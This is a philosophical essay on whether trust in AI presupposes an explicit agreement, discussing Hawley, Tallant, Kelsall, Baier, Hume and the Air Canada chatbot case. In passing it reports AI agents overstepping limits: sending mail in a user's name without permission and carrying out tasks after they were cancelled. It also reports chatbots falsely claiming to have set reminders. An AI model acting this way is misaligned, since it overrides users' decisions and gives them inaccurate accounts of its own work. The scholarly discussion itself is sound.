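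Kirton argues that it would be ad hoc to insist that these people must have had an implicit commitment just because they trusted, when the explicit terms were supposed to cancel any such commitment. A defender of Hawley can answer that feeling betrayed is different from being betrayed, and that her account explains when the complaint is justified. That seems right, but as Kirton says, it leaves the feeling unexplained. The examples also show that explicit terms don't always settle what people trust each other to do, since the veteran and the couple understood the terms and still trusted for something else.

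### A shop that nobody used and a dinner that came late

Tallant accepted most of Hawley's account in 2017 but thought her definitions gave the wrong answer when people had unrelated reasons for not relying on someone. In *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, Hilary is looking for a Christmas present. An online retailer promises to deliver in time, and she has good reason to believe it because it has done so before and she knows the staff. But a local shop sells the same thing for less, and she likes to support local businesses, so she buys it there. Hilary believes the retailer has a commitment but doesn't rely on it to meet it. By Hawley's definition she distrusts the retailer, which is plainly wrong. Ethel, who turned down Alice's offer to water her plants, would likewise count as distrusting Alice.

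In his revised account, a person who believes someone has a commitment can trust them without relying on them, provided she believes she could rely on them if she called on them. She distrusts them only if she doesn't rely on them because she doubts their reliability.

The retailer example may be open to objection because a retailer is a company. In *Trusting groups*, Bennett (2023) reports that Hawley was sceptical about trust in groups because she thought the distinction between trust and reliance didn't apply to them. The example of Ethel's friends makes the point without a company. But Hawley's doubt is awkward for anyone who wants to apply her account to AI, since most developers are companies.

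Five years later Tallant rejected his own repair too. In his example, Elizabeth orders food for a work dinner that may decide her promotion, then hears from a friend that the delivery company is sincere but incompetent. She is now sure the food will be late, but she has no time to arrange anything else, so she keeps the order and hopes for the best. She still thinks the company has a commitment, and Tallant says she is still relying on it. Hawley's definition and his repair therefore both imply that she trusts the company to deliver on time, although she clearly no longer does.

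The example is less damaging to Hawley than Tallant suggests. He quotes her explanation of reliance, on which a person can rely on someone they doubt, but not on someone they outright believe will fail. By that standard Elizabeth has stopped relying on the company. Hawley's definition then implies that she distrusts it, which is sensible, since she has just learned that it can't keep its promises. But the objection works if we change the example slightly, so that Elizabeth thinks only that the food will probably be late. She can then still be relying on the company, and it would still be odd to say that she trusts it.

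### From commitments to what ought to happen

Tallant's new account drops both reliance and commitment:

A trusts B to do X if and only if A believes both that B ought to do X and that B would do X if called upon.

By this definition, Hilary trusts the retailer and Elizabeth no longer trusts the delivery company. Tallant holds that A distrusts B only if A believes that B ought to do X but that it is unclear whether B would. Strangely, this means that Elizabeth distrusts the company while she thinks the food may be late, but merely lacks trust once she is certain it will be.

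Tallant uses two senses of "ought" to distinguish two kinds of trust, one moral and one predictive. Someone who has promised to water the plants ought morally to water them. A sturdy, well-maintained ladder ought to take a person's weight, but only in the sense that one would expect it to. Only a breach of the moral kind of trust deserves blame. Tallant distinguishes even predictive trust from reliance. A driver may rely on a car that keeps breaking down to make one last journey, hoping that it will, without trusting it in either sense.

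One of Tallant's examples shows why he thinks a commitment is not enough for moral trust. A detective learns that a blackmailer has made a man agree to rob a shop, and she plans to catch him in the act. At the last minute the man refuses. By Hawley's definition the detective trusted him, since she believed he had a commitment and relied on him to meet it. But he never promised her anything, and she could hardly feel betrayed. The parent at home with the wine was not party to a promise either, so the two cases must differ in something other than whom the promise was made to. Tallant answers that the detective thought the man ought to rob the shop only in the predictive sense of "ought".

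*Demoralising Trust* disputes that the other kind of trust has to be moral. It argues for an account based on commitment, without morality, because people often trust without judging anyone's moral qualities and sometimes expect more than morality demands.

Tallant's predictive trust fits many uses of AI. The loan officer who knows her model's pattern can say that it ought to be right about most of the next salaried applicants. She doesn't have to suppose that the model has any commitments, and nobody has to state any. But a failure could not count as a betrayal, so most philosophers would call this kind of trust confident reliance.

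Tallant also has a good answer to the case of the armed strangers. Hawley asked whether trust would be appropriate in the desert, but people often trust when they shouldn't. If one traveller believes that fellow travellers ought not to shoot each other, and leaves his gun alone for that reason, then he trusts the stranger, even if he is foolish to do so. Hawley's own definition implies this too, because it requires a belief in a commitment rather than an actual commitment. Trust can therefore exist without any commitment, so it can hardly need one that both sides have stated and accepted.

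### Trust without reliance

Kelsall (2024), in *Towards a Non-Reliance Commitment Account of Trust*, keeps Hawley's notion of commitment but, like Tallant, does not require reliance for trust. On his account, to trust someone is to believe that they would keep a commitment if one relied on them to keep it. Hawley used "trust" to mean relying on someone to keep a commitment that one believes they have, which Kelsall calls "trusting reliance".

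Trust and reliance can occur separately. One of Kelsall's examples is a regulator that has to treat three organisations equally. Because one of them is untrustworthy, it supervises all three closely. It trusts the other two, although it is not in a position to rely on them in the ordinary way. In another example, Sam's wife has cheated on him. He wants the marriage to recover, so he stops himself from checking up on her despite his serious doubts. Kelsall says that Sam relies on her now and will trust her later, if the doubts fade. Kelsall also cites studies of couples in which people who stayed after an affair often gave reasons other than trust, such as keeping the family together, and treated their urge to monitor their partner as a sign of how little they trusted them.

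On Kelsall's account, a hospital that audits its AI systems every year may trust some of them completely and audit them because its rules require audits of every system. If monitoring drives out trust, the hospital doesn't trust any of them.

Kelsall has to explain how trust can be betrayed, since merely believing that a friend would make a good cat-sitter doesn't expose anyone to being let down. He accepts this and says that people become open to betrayal when they act on their trust by relying on someone. He adds that they are justified in expecting something of that person only if the person has accepted being relied on, which Kant never did with the neighbours who used him as a clock. Kelsall's account comes closer than the others to requiring an agreement, but he allows the acceptance to be implicit.

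The four accounts give these verdicts if Elizabeth thinks that her dinner will probably be late, and if the traveller in the desert expects the stranger to spare him but doesn't think that the stranger owes him anything:

| Case | Hawley | Tallant's repair (2017) | Tallant's "ought" account (2022) | Kelsall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A parent counts on the promised lift | Trust | Trust | Trust | Trust |
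| Hilary buys from the local shop instead | Distrust | Trust | Trust | Trust |
| Elizabeth waits for her dinner | Trust | Trust | Distrust | Reliance without trust |
| A traveller expects to be spared | Neither | Neither | Predictive trust only | Neither |

The verdicts would be the same if the friend, the retailer and the delivery company had taken on their commitments without stating them, as long as the people counting on those commitments knew about them.

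### What happened to "contractual trust"

In *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, Tallant defined "contractual trust", his name for trusting someone to do something, before he introduced Hawley's theory and asked whether commitments could explain such trust. Someone who thought trust had nothing to do with commitments could therefore still agree that contractual trust exists. By 2022 Tallant was writing about "3-placed trust" instead and no longer thought commitments were central to it.

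Hawley conceded, in a passage that McGlynn quotes, that her own notion of trustworthiness is "quasi-contractual". She meant that it involves being scrupulous about keeping promises and cautious about making them, whereas people hope for much more than that from their friends and partners.

In the AI literature, "contractual trust" came to require a contract, which could be implicit for Jacovi and colleagues but had to be explicit for Mehrotra and colleagues. This changed the meaning of the claim that all trust in AI is contractual. In Tallant's sense, the claim means only that anyone who trusts an AI system trusts it to do something in particular, which is close to a truism unless people can also trust a system in general. In Mehrotra and colleagues' sense, it means that anyone who trusts an AI system trusts it to keep terms that somebody has set out. Nothing in Tallant supports this second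 claim.

Hawley's notion of commitment would supply the step missing from Jacovi and colleagues' argument, from what a user expects to what a developer is obliged to do. But if they borrow it, they also have to accept unstated commitments, and these refute the constitutive reading, on which there is no trust without an explicit agreement. Hawley trusted her dinner guests to leave the cutlery alone, though they had never agreed to, and she could have felt betrayed if one of them had pocketed a fork.

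### Machines without customs

The best reply is that Hawley's unstated commitments all have a source. Guests know about the cutlery because they have been to dinner before, and friends know what friends do for each other. A machine has no upbringing, job or friends to give rise to such commitments. Kelsall strengthens this reply by pointing out that people trust someone *as* something, and that what they may expect depends on the relationship. They can expect goodwill from a friend, but may need only a commitment to public service from a politician. It is much harder to say whether people trust an email agent as a secretary, a spam filter, or a stranger who has the password. If nothing settles the matter, the user is in the same position as the people in Hawley's desert example, where trust is inappropriate until somebody makes a promise. Explicit terms would then be necessary with machines,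 even though they are optional between people.

The reply is right about some cases. No custom settled whether the assistant that Claire Vo disconnected should have forgotten the emails it had already copied. Hawley thought that mismatched expectations can lead to distrust, and suspected that cultural differences cause some of the mismatches. The developers and users of a new product may differ in a similar way. In *Trust and distrust between patient and doctor*, Hawley (2015) holds that healthy trust requires a good understanding of which expectations are reasonable. Patients can draw on the long history of medicine for this, but email agents have no such history. Where no custom settles the question, a written statement may be the only way for a user to know what she can reasonably expect. To that extent, the reply supports the evidential reading.

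Most of what people want from an email agent is already expected of human assistants. Every human assistant knows not to send messages in the boss's name without permission, and Katie Jacobs Stanton didn't need to consult any terms before complaining that her AI assistant had done so. Nor does anyone need a contract to know that an assistant should stop when told to. A company that sells its product as an assistant invites people to apply the customs of that job. Some of those customs plainly apply to the agent, and it is unclear whether others do, regardless of whether the program or its developer has to answer for them.

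Unclear commitments don't prevent trust, either. *Political Trust Commitment and Responsiveness* (2019) treats trust in officials as a judgement about what commitments they have and whether they are fulfilling them. Voters trust and distrust politicians even while they disagree about what those commitments are. A user who believes that her agent should and will wait for approval trusts it to wait, even if her belief has no basis. The reply therefore can't defend the constitutive reading. It also doesn't show that users need an agreement. Vo needed to know what disconnecting the assistant would do, and she could have learned that from a clear notice on the settings page without being asked for her consent.

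Explicit terms can also take commitments away. On Hawley's account, customs and expectations create commitments only if nobody disowns them. The disclaimers in AI companies' consumer terms look very much like an attempt to do so. If they work, a company can advertise an assistant and then cancel in writing most of what people would expect from one. Like Hawley's over-cautious person, it would run little risk of breaking its commitments. But the veteran on the raft knew the rules too, so there is little reason to think that users who had read the disclaimers would expect less or feel less betrayed.

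## Whether the system or its developer holds the commitment

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could get the reduction by filling in a form within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, sent in the form within a week, and then learned that the airline did not allow retroactive claims. The chatbot's answer had included a link to a page with the correct rule.

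Somebody seems to have broken their word to Moffatt, but it is hard to say who. The airline put the chatbot on its site, and the chatbot produced an answer that perhaps no employee ever approved. Anyone who thinks trust in AI presupposes an agreement has to settle this, because an agreement needs a party who can make it and keep it.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a case before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its agents or representatives, including chatbots, told customers. Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the airline's chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and ordered it to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

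Rivers based his finding on negligent misrepresentation, not a broken promise. Negligent misrepresentation occurs when a business carelessly gives misleading information to someone to whom it owes a duty of care, and that person reasonably relies on the information and loses money. The duty came from the relationship between a company and its customer, not from any agreement about the chatbot. Only Air Canada invoked a contract, and that defence failed because the airline never produced the relevant terms. The damages were the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the reduced fares, which is the amount Moffatt would have saved if the promise had been kept.

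### Reliance and nothing more

A tribunal can hold a company liable without deciding whether customers can trust its chatbot. Ryan (2020) argues in *In AI We Trust* that people can rely on an AI system but can't trust it. They can be confident in it, think it competent and be vulnerable to it, he says, but to trust it they would also have to believe that it has the right motive, either goodwill or a sense of what it owes them. He rules out both motives because an AI system feels nothing for the people who count on it and nobody can sensibly hold it responsible.

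Ryan borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats the women who work for him well because he fears legal sanctions. The women can rely on him but don't trust him. Ryan also discusses an imagined robot chauffeur that refuses to drive through a red light when its owner's wife needs to get to hospital. Herman Tavani, who came up with the example, says he would feel let down, but admits that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because its programming left it no choice.

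One objection is that people do trust AI systems, or at least say they do. Al, in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, points out that critics of trust in AI also have to explain why people can trust animals and institutions but not machines. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, add that people ordinarily say they trust their own well-maintained car and distrust their neighbour's old wreck. If nobody can trust a car, then many people are wrong about their own attitudes.

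Ryan accepts that people say they trust AI, but he calls this trust misplaced because AI is not something that can be trusted. He also thinks talk of trusting AI is dangerous, since a company that gets people to treat its product as a responsible party can blame the product. Air Canada later tried something very similar with its chatbot. But this danger doesn't show that machines lack commitments, and the tribunal addressed it by holding the company responsible, regardless of how customers felt about the chatbot.

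Ryan's argument also depends on motives, which Hawley's account of trust leaves out. On her account, trusting someone means relying on them to meet a commitment, so a machine without goodwill could still be trusted if it could have commitments. Ryan was writing about narrow AI, which performs specific tasks, and regarded more general systems as speculative. His argument works well for a credit-scoring model, but an agent that can discuss its instructions and say what it will do next needs a separate argument.

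### What a cancer detector ought to do

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) think that AI systems have obligations they never agreed to, much as a heart ought to pump blood and is defective if it doesn't. They consider an AI system trustworthy to do something to the extent that it is disposed to meet the obligations that come from its functions. Some functions come from what the designers intended, and others come from history. For example, knives still exist partly because earlier knives cut well and this benefited people, so a knife ought to cut, whatever its maker intended. When the two kinds of function conflict, Simion and Kelp give priority to the historical one.

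Simion and Kelp appeal to a system's history because its design alone gives the wrong answer. One could extend Hawley's account to machines by treating a system's design as its commitments. If the designers of a cancer detector then left out the ability to recognise the most ordinary tumours, the detector would keep all its commitments while missing them, and would be just as trustworthy as a detector that found them. Hawley could say that people take on further commitments when they enter a role, and that a detector does so by being a cancer detector. But only particular detectors have design plans, not cancer detectors in general, so it is unclear where the further commitments would come from. Simion and Kelp answer that people keep making cancer detectors because the detectors find tumours, so any cancer detector ought to find them.

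They also reject Hawley's idea that one can be trustworthy by committing to very little. A self-driving car that won't commit to taking anyone anywhere breaks no commitments, but it is hardly trustworthy.

If Simion and Kelp are right, an AI system can have obligations that nobody wrote down or accepted, but it is not clear that the system owes them *to* anyone. Choi, in *The Trustworthiness of AI*, objects that a system can have a function without being obliged to fulfil it. Kelp and Simion reply that the system is obliged to fulfil its function only when it is working normally in normal conditions, so a satellite navigation device that nobody ever installs has violated no obligation. This limit makes the obligation more reasonable, but it doesn't explain why a driver could complain that the device had wronged her.

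A worn-out ladder ought to hold a person's weight even if everyone expects it to break. This "ought" is stronger than Tallant's predictive one, but it expresses only a standard for how ladders should work, not an obligation to anyone. Kelp and Simion think such standards may be enough for betrayal, because they entitle people to expect good performance rather than merely predict it. By that reasoning, a failing heart could betray its owner in the same sense that a friend could, which is a good reason to doubt that such standards are enough.

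Another objection is that a system's function may serve someone other than its users. Kelp and Simion report an example from the philosopher J. Adam Carter, in which YouTube's recommender system is perfect at keeping people watching but spreads conspiracy theories. They answer that the system would then be trustworthy at keeping people watching, just as someone can be a trustworthy gang member, and that morality governs how people use the system instead. This answer is consistent but offers users little reassurance, because a product may survive by benefiting someone else. If Air Canada kept its chatbot mainly to save on call-centre staff, the chatbot might have been fulfilling its function when it misled Moffatt.

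### The company behind the system

Ryan accepts that people can trust the companies that make and run AI. He gives the example of eBay, whose users rely on its website and algorithms but trust the company to protect them from fraud. Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, similarly argues that trustworthy AI requires both reliable technology and trustworthy people around it. On this view, the people and companies behind an AI system may hold many commitments, but the system itself holds none.

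Companies are much better placed than programs to hold a commitment. They can sign contracts, pay compensation and appear before a tribunal, and they remain after replacing one model with another. The company that holds the commitment need not have built the system. Rivers held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot without asking who had developed it.

Some people think it is unfair to hold makers responsible when a system learns and acts in ways they can't control. Ryan replies that companies are already responsible for the safety of their products, and that making a product more autonomous doesn't change this. If a carmaker could blame a crash on the car's own decisions, it could put cars on the road sooner, but people would be less safe.

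Hawley's doubts about groups are harder to answer. According to Bennett, she gave two reasons to think that people don't need the idea of trusting a group. The first is that a person who tells someone something chooses her words and takes responsibility for their truth, and the listener can trust her, whereas an organisation's statements come out of its internal mechanisms. The second is that when people seem to resent an organisation, they really resent some of its members or the wider social structure. The first worry is stronger for chatbots built on language models, since often no employee has chosen or even seen their sentences.

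Bennett answers that organisations do choose their words. He imagines a town where people suspect a factory of polluting the water. They could test the waste water themselves, study the evidence the company gave the regulator, or take the company's word that it isn't polluting. Only the last option requires them to trust the company, and its statement could mislead them because the company chose the words.

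Bennett concedes that anger at a company may not be quite like resentment of a person. Many people were furious with BP after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, but a company can't feel the pain of the people it has harmed, and BP's negligence probably involved no personal slight against those who were angry. He still thinks that trust in groups differs from reliance. A corrupt politician may rely on anti-corruption bodies to be useless, but it would be odd to say that he trusts them, because trusting them means being confident that they will act on their commitments.

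Bennett says a group can be trusted only if it can make commitments, understand and act on them, and respond to reasons that others give it. Companies make commitments whenever they sign contracts or take on legal duties, and these are not just the commitments of their employees. People can stay confident in an organisation after its staff have changed, and can doubt one whose staff are honest because its bureaucracy defeats their efforts.

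Bennett's argument is a good answer to the claim that people can only rely on companies, not trust them, but it leaves open whether a company can betray anyone. He deliberately avoids defining trust in terms of resentment, and he allows that some failures of trust are let-downs rather than betrayals. If trust must be open to betrayal, his argument needs more support. The best candidates for betrayal by a company are cases in which it has bound itself to a particular customer, as when it takes payment for a service and then doesn't provide it. The customer can then complain that the company owed her something, without supposing that it has feelings.

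### The missing developer

For Jacovi and colleagues, the developer is the only party that a contract obliges, but their definitions don't mention the developer. Near the end of their paper, they say that trusting a model because one trusts its developer is a kind of trust between people, and they leave it out of their account of trust in AI.

They think a person's trustworthiness depends on intent and on outside events, such as catching a cold at the wrong moment. Their definition of warranted trust considers only capability, so it doesn't apply to developers. They try to connect intent to capability by saying that the developer's intent shows in what the model can do.

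But developers' intentions often don't match their models' capabilities, since a well-meaning developer can build a model that fails and a careless one can get lucky. Intentions also concern what the developer will do later. Suppose a company has decided to retrain its email agent next month so that it stops asking for approval. Today the agent still asks every time, so it is trustworthy by the 2021 definitions, and a user who has watched it ask has warranted trust. She doesn't know about the planned change, and she couldn't find out by testing the current model.

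Jacovi and colleagues could remove the tension by giving up the obligation. A contract would then be only a specification, and trust in AI would be confident reliance by people who attribute intentions to the system. Alternatively, they could say the user relies on the model to behave as expected and trusts the developer to ensure it does. This seems better, because it explains why a user complains to the company when her agent changes overnight. But it undermines the claim that all trust in AI is contractual, since the trust that comes with an obligation would be trust in the developer.

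### "I will remind you tomorrow"

None of Bennett's three requirements mentions consciousness or feelings. If they are enough for a company, an AI agent might be able to meet them too.

Some agents can partly keep track of a commitment. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) put agents in simulated workplace chats. In each chat, the agent had promised a member of staff to do something later, such as book a room once an agenda was final, and then someone cancelled. Only the person who had received the promise, their named delegate, or someone authorised by the operator's policy could release the agent, so a manager's rank alone was not enough.

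Without a policy on who could cancel a task, one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, carried it out in 69% of runs after the right person had cancelled it directly. It would acknowledge the cancellation and then go ahead a few turns later, much as OpenClaw lost Summer Yue's instruction. Larger models tended to make the opposite mistake. When a colleague with no authority to cancel the promise told them to drop it, Qwen3.8-27B did so in 89% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83%. A one-paragraph policy raised GPT-6.1 Sol's overall accuracy from 50% to 81%. GPT-6 Luna's accuracy was 49% with the policy alone and 83% when it also kept a ledger of its promises.

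So some agents can recognise a commitment, act on it and respond to reasons, though not very dependably. But in these experiments the researchers had written the promises into the record beforehand, and the agents treated promises they hadn't made as their own. An agent can manage a promise without being the one who owes it, as a secretary can manage an employer's appointments.

Philosophers have so far written more about whether language models can assert things or apologise than about whether they can make promises. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, find strong reasons both for and against the view that chatbots can make assertions. They propose an intermediate category, "proto-assertion", based on how the ability to assert develops. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) argues that chatbots can offer only rote apologies because they lack the necessary linguistic and moral agency.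 Promises seem closer to apologies than to assertions, because someone who promises also takes responsibility for her actions, though for future ones rather than past ones. If chatbots can't take responsibility, their promises are rote as well.

Promises also require the speaker to be able to act later, which many chatbots can't do. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies chatbots that say things like "I will remind you tomorrow" although they won't run again until the user writes. An ordinary broken promise could have been kept, but this one is already impossible to keep when the user reads it because of how the system is configured. Other chatbots say they have set a reminder when they haven't, or promise one without using the reminder tool they have.

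The researchers tested models on 293 requests to do something later. Without tools or information about their own limits, four small open models failed in 45.9% of responses, and GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4%. Telling the small models that they ran only when the user wrote cut their failures nearly in half, but describing the setup made no difference when a scheduling tool was available. Given GPT-6.1 Sol's low failure rate, the better models may soon stop making most empty promises. But even a model that knows its limits can't compensate someone who misses a flight because a reminder never came.

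On Ryan's view, such a chatbot is just unreliable. Simion and Kelp could say that it has violated an obligation if reminding people is one of its functions. Neither identifies anyone who has to put things right. The company can put things right, and it decided whether to give the chatbot a scheduler and what to tell it about its limits. For now at least, the company is the better candidate to hold the commitment.

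A company could make promises through a chatbot, as it does through its staff. Companies routinely authorise staff to commit them, and when a clerk promises a refund at the counter, the shop has promised it. Promise theory, which engineers have used since 2004 to describe systems of independent agents, seems to count against this. Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, states its basic rule as "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent but itself," which would mean that a chatbot could never promise a refund on behalf of an airline. But the theory uses "agent" and "promise" so widely that Burgess says even door handles make promises, so its rule may not apply to promises in the ordinary business sense.

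The theory is more helpful about what the two sides have agreed to. One agent offers some behaviour, another accepts some behaviour, and only the overlap can take effect:

b(effective) = b(offered) ∩ b(accepted).

A developer might offer an agent that asks for approval before sending or deleting mail, while a user expects it to ask before sending or archiving mail. They have agreed only about sending, though each may believe that they have agreed about everything.

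Burgess also holds that responsibility flows "downstream" to whoever receives a service. He argues that users choose to depend on the service and should arrange alternatives, so blaming a chatbot for a bad answer doesn't help. This is sensible advice for an engineer who has to keep a data centre running. Rivers took nearly the opposite view, seeing no reason why customers should check one part of a company's website against another. The two views are partly compatible, because Burgess treats blame as a separate matter for people and the law. But his principle would be a poor way to assign blame when the company wrote the rule and the customer's grandmother had just died.

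Companies don't have to honor everything their chatbots tell customers. If a customer tricks a chatbot into offering free flights for life, she has little reason to feel betrayed when the airline refuses. Rivers's requirement that reliance be reasonable would rule out her claim, but Moffatt's successful claim met it, because an airline might plausibly set a 90-day deadline for a refund form.

After Moffatt complained, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. An update might protect the next customer, but if the chatbot's answer had counted as the airline's promise to Moffatt, the update could not have cancelled it, because only Moffatt could have released the airline from it.

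## Trust that comes before any agreement

Jake Moffatt trusted Air Canada because of a definite statement about refunds, but babies trust their parents before they can understand any statement. Baier thought moral philosophers had paid far too much attention to trust in people who have made an agreement. She called this a "limit case" of trust and gave several reasons for not treating it as the model for other kinds.

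### What a baby can't agree to

One of her arguments is that infants trust their parents but can't make agreements, because they can neither understand nor accept terms. If so, some trust exists without an agreement.

Babies can't make agreements, but Baier argues that they trust, since they accept food from whoever looks after them and let that person come close. A newborn that refused its mother's milk as if it might be poisoned would not live long. She concludes that some readiness to trust must be innate in any species whose young depend on others for food.

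A defender of the constitutive reading, on which there is no trust without an explicit agreement, could say that the baby is only relying on its mother. It has no idea that anyone owes it milk, so it is unclear that it could feel betrayed. This is a fair doubt about newborns, but much weaker for a child of three or four. In her Tanner lectures of 1991, Baier retells a John Updike story in which a father persuades his three-year-old son, Harold, to jump into the deep end of a swimming pool by telling him that he will catch him. The father misses, and Harold goes under before his father pulls him out. Harold goes on trusting his father for the rest of his childhood, but distrusts his mother, who slapped his father at the poolside. If Harold's trust had rested on what his father said, it should have ended when his father failed to catch him.

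Parents who learned that their child would die within ten years, long before she could repay their care, would still owe her the same care. What they owe her therefore doesn't depend on a deal in which she looks after them when they are old. Grown children and ageing parents do make such agreements, but Baier argues that these can't turn the earlier care into one half of a bargain.

### Trust that nobody chose

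Baier's next argument, which applies to adults too, is that nobody can make an agreement without noticing it or deciding to, but people can trust that way. For example, they fall asleep on trains among strangers, and British burglars and police used to trust each other not to carry deadly weapons.

Trust in software often grows gradually. Someone who spends the first week checking every draft her email agent writes may notice in the third month that she has stopped reading them, without being able to say when she began to trust the agent.

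Baier also thinks that people can't trust at will. Saying "Trust me!" may reassure someone who already trusts the speaker, but anyone else will want to know why they should. Promises are an exception, because a person can decide to accept a promise, and so can decide to trust a stranger for a limited time on a limited matter. Baier thinks this is why promises make a poor model for other kinds of trust.

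She suggests a higher standard for *proper* trust, which should survive both sides becoming aware of it and should give the person trusted some chance to accept or refuse it. A man who doesn't know that his neighbour is counting on him can't refuse. On this view, only proper trust requires such a chance, which is much less than an explicit agreement. A company that learns that people are asking its chatbot for medical advice has this chance, since it can tell them not to.

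### Contracts between unequals

Contracts work best between parties who are about equally able to enforce them. But much trust is between unequal people, such as children and parents or patients and surgeons. Baier concludes that anyone who studies trust through contracts will miss most of it.

Baier gives the example of marriage in the past. A wife's property and work became her husband's, so she had little left to promise. The one serious promise open to her was the marriage vow, which had fixed terms and was often made under duress. Husbands nevertheless trusted their wives to bring up their children. Baier suspects that the great moral philosophers overlooked this kind of trust because most of them were men who, as adults, had few dealings with women.

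This argument shows that an agreement does less for the weaker party, who can't bargain over the terms and may not be able to enforce them. It doesn't show that trust between unequals can exist without an agreement, since unequal people can make agreements too. AI companies' consumer terms put users in the weaker party's position. A user is far freer than a bride was, because she can choose another product, but the Loyal Agents project found that four leading companies all put the risk on the user. Anyone who wants trust in AI to rest on agreements has to explain how users could get a say in them.

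Contracts also reduce the need for trust. According to Baier, they let strangers who distrust each other deal at little risk, whereas trusting someone normally means accepting a risk. In the Tanner lectures she imagines a woman who can count on getting flowers every birthday because the sender has given his bank a standing order. It would be at least ironic to say that the woman trusts him to remember.

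### Two rowers and two farmers

Finally, Baier argues that promising is an invention, and that people can use it only where some trust already exists. She takes much of this argument from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume.

Hume argued that ordinary humanity would lead people to help someone in misery even if they had no duty to, but that no similar natural feeling leads them to keep promises. He concluded that the obligation to keep promises must come from a practice that people have set up. UC Davis' *Notes on Hume's Treatise* quotes him as saying that promises "have no force, antecedent to human conventions".

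The convention can't have begun with a promise, so Hume needed to show that people can coordinate without one. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, he describes two men who row a boat together "without any promise or contract". Each benefits only if both row, and each can see at once if the other stops. Hume thought money and language became established the same way. Language is an awkward example for anyone who thinks explicit agreements come first, because people can't state terms until they share some words.

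Promises become useful when people have to act at different times. Pomona College's course notes *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023) explain this with Hume's case of two farmers. One must harvest today and the other tomorrow, and each harvest needs two people. Suppose that help is worth ten sacks of corn to the farmer who gets it, and that the work is as bad for the helper as losing three sacks (invented figures). If both help, each gains seven sacks overall. But once the first crop is in, its owner can keep his ten sacks and stay at home the next day. His neighbour foresees this and refuses to help, so neither gains anything.

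A promise changes the calculation because, in Hume's account, a person who breaks one risks never being trusted again. Suppose that his neighbours' future trust is worth T sacks to the first farmer. Keeping his word costs him 3 sacks and breaking it costs him T, so he has a selfish reason to keep it only if

T > 3.

Where nobody trusts anybody's word, a promise changes nothing, because the penalty for breaking one works only if people are already willing to trust those who make promises. This is part of what Baier means when she says that promising needs a climate of trust. She thinks it also needs older and simpler kinds of trust, in friends and family, and enough trust in strangers for barter or a handshake.

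Hume's example of the rowers proves that people can cooperate without promises, which is all he needed to explain how promising could begin. But the two men may only be relying on each other rather than trusting each other. Either can stop as soon as the other does, so neither risks much.

Skyrms (2008), in *Trust, risk, and the social contract*, casts doubt on Baier's claim that some trust must be innate. He analyses another of Hume's examples, in which neighbours have to drain a meadow, and finds that an innate tendency to trust is unnecessary once we consider how social networks form. People who can choose whom they work with can stay with partners who do their share and leave those who don't. If Skyrms is right, Baier needs a different explanation of how trust starts. But this does not support the contractual view, because people can choose partners this way without a contract.

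### The regress

Baier's points about promising can be turned into an argument against the constitutive reading:

1. A person can trust someone only if the two of them have already made an explicit agreement.
2. A person can accept an explicit agreement only if she already trusts someone, at least to mean what they say.
3. So every case of trust needs an earlier agreement, and every agreement needs an earlier case of trust.
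4. Nobody's past contains an endless series of agreements.
5. So nobody has ever trusted anyone.

The conclusion is false, so at least one of the first two statements must be false. The first is the constitutive reading. Baier made a related point in *The possibility of sustaining trust* (1994) about philosophers who base morality on an imaginary agreement. They must assume that breaking agreements is wrong, and breaking a promise is one way of betraying trust one has encouraged.

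A defender might reject the second statement instead. People often sign contracts with companies they distrust, because they expect a judge to enforce the contracts. But then they trust the judge, with whom they have no agreement. If they count on the judge only because he fears punishment, someone else has to be ready to punish him, and so on. Baier argued that trust can end this series of enforcers, as one of her critics, the philosopher Adrian Piper, reports in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*.

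Children learn to talk, and later to promise, from adults they already trust. The regress argument refutes the constitutive reading only when combined with this fact, because the defender has a better way to stop the regress, which is to say that the first agreement rested on reliance alone. On this account, two wary strangers each predict that the other will keep a bargain, so they make one, and only then begin to trust. The account is coherent, but people don't come to trust this way.

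Trust that comes before any agreement doesn't refute the evidential reading, on which trust without an agreement can't be well founded. A baby trusts careful and careless parents alike, so such early trust may be blind. The evidential reading also doesn't lead to a regress of agreements, because a person's grounds for believing that someone will keep an agreement can be a record of kept agreements, which is evidence and not a further agreement. A defender of this reading can consistently say that well-founded trust needs both stated terms and a good record.

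Baier has a separate argument against the evidential reading. An older child can have plenty of evidence that her parents care about her health and success, even if they care mainly out of pride or a wish to continue the family name. She has good grounds for trusting them with both, without any agreement. A defender of the evidential reading would have to limit it to some kinds of trust, such as trust in machines.

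How trust begins does not affect the practical reading of the claim. Either way, a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool may be owed a written statement of what the tool can do.

### Could the agreement be implicit?

Defenders of the contractual view can reply that everyday trust rests on implicit agreements. On their view, train passengers have tacitly agreed to leave each other alone, and Hume's rowers have tacitly agreed to row. Hume himself wrote that "convention and agreement" fix the meanings of words, though he can't have meant an explicit agreement.

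Implicit agreement reasonably describes some of Baier's examples. The burglars and the police presumably knew about their arrangement, and either side could have ended it by starting to carry guns. But it doesn't fit the baby, or the man whose neighbour secretly counts on him. If someone says those cases also involve an implicit agreement, they are using "agreement" to mean only that somebody trusts.

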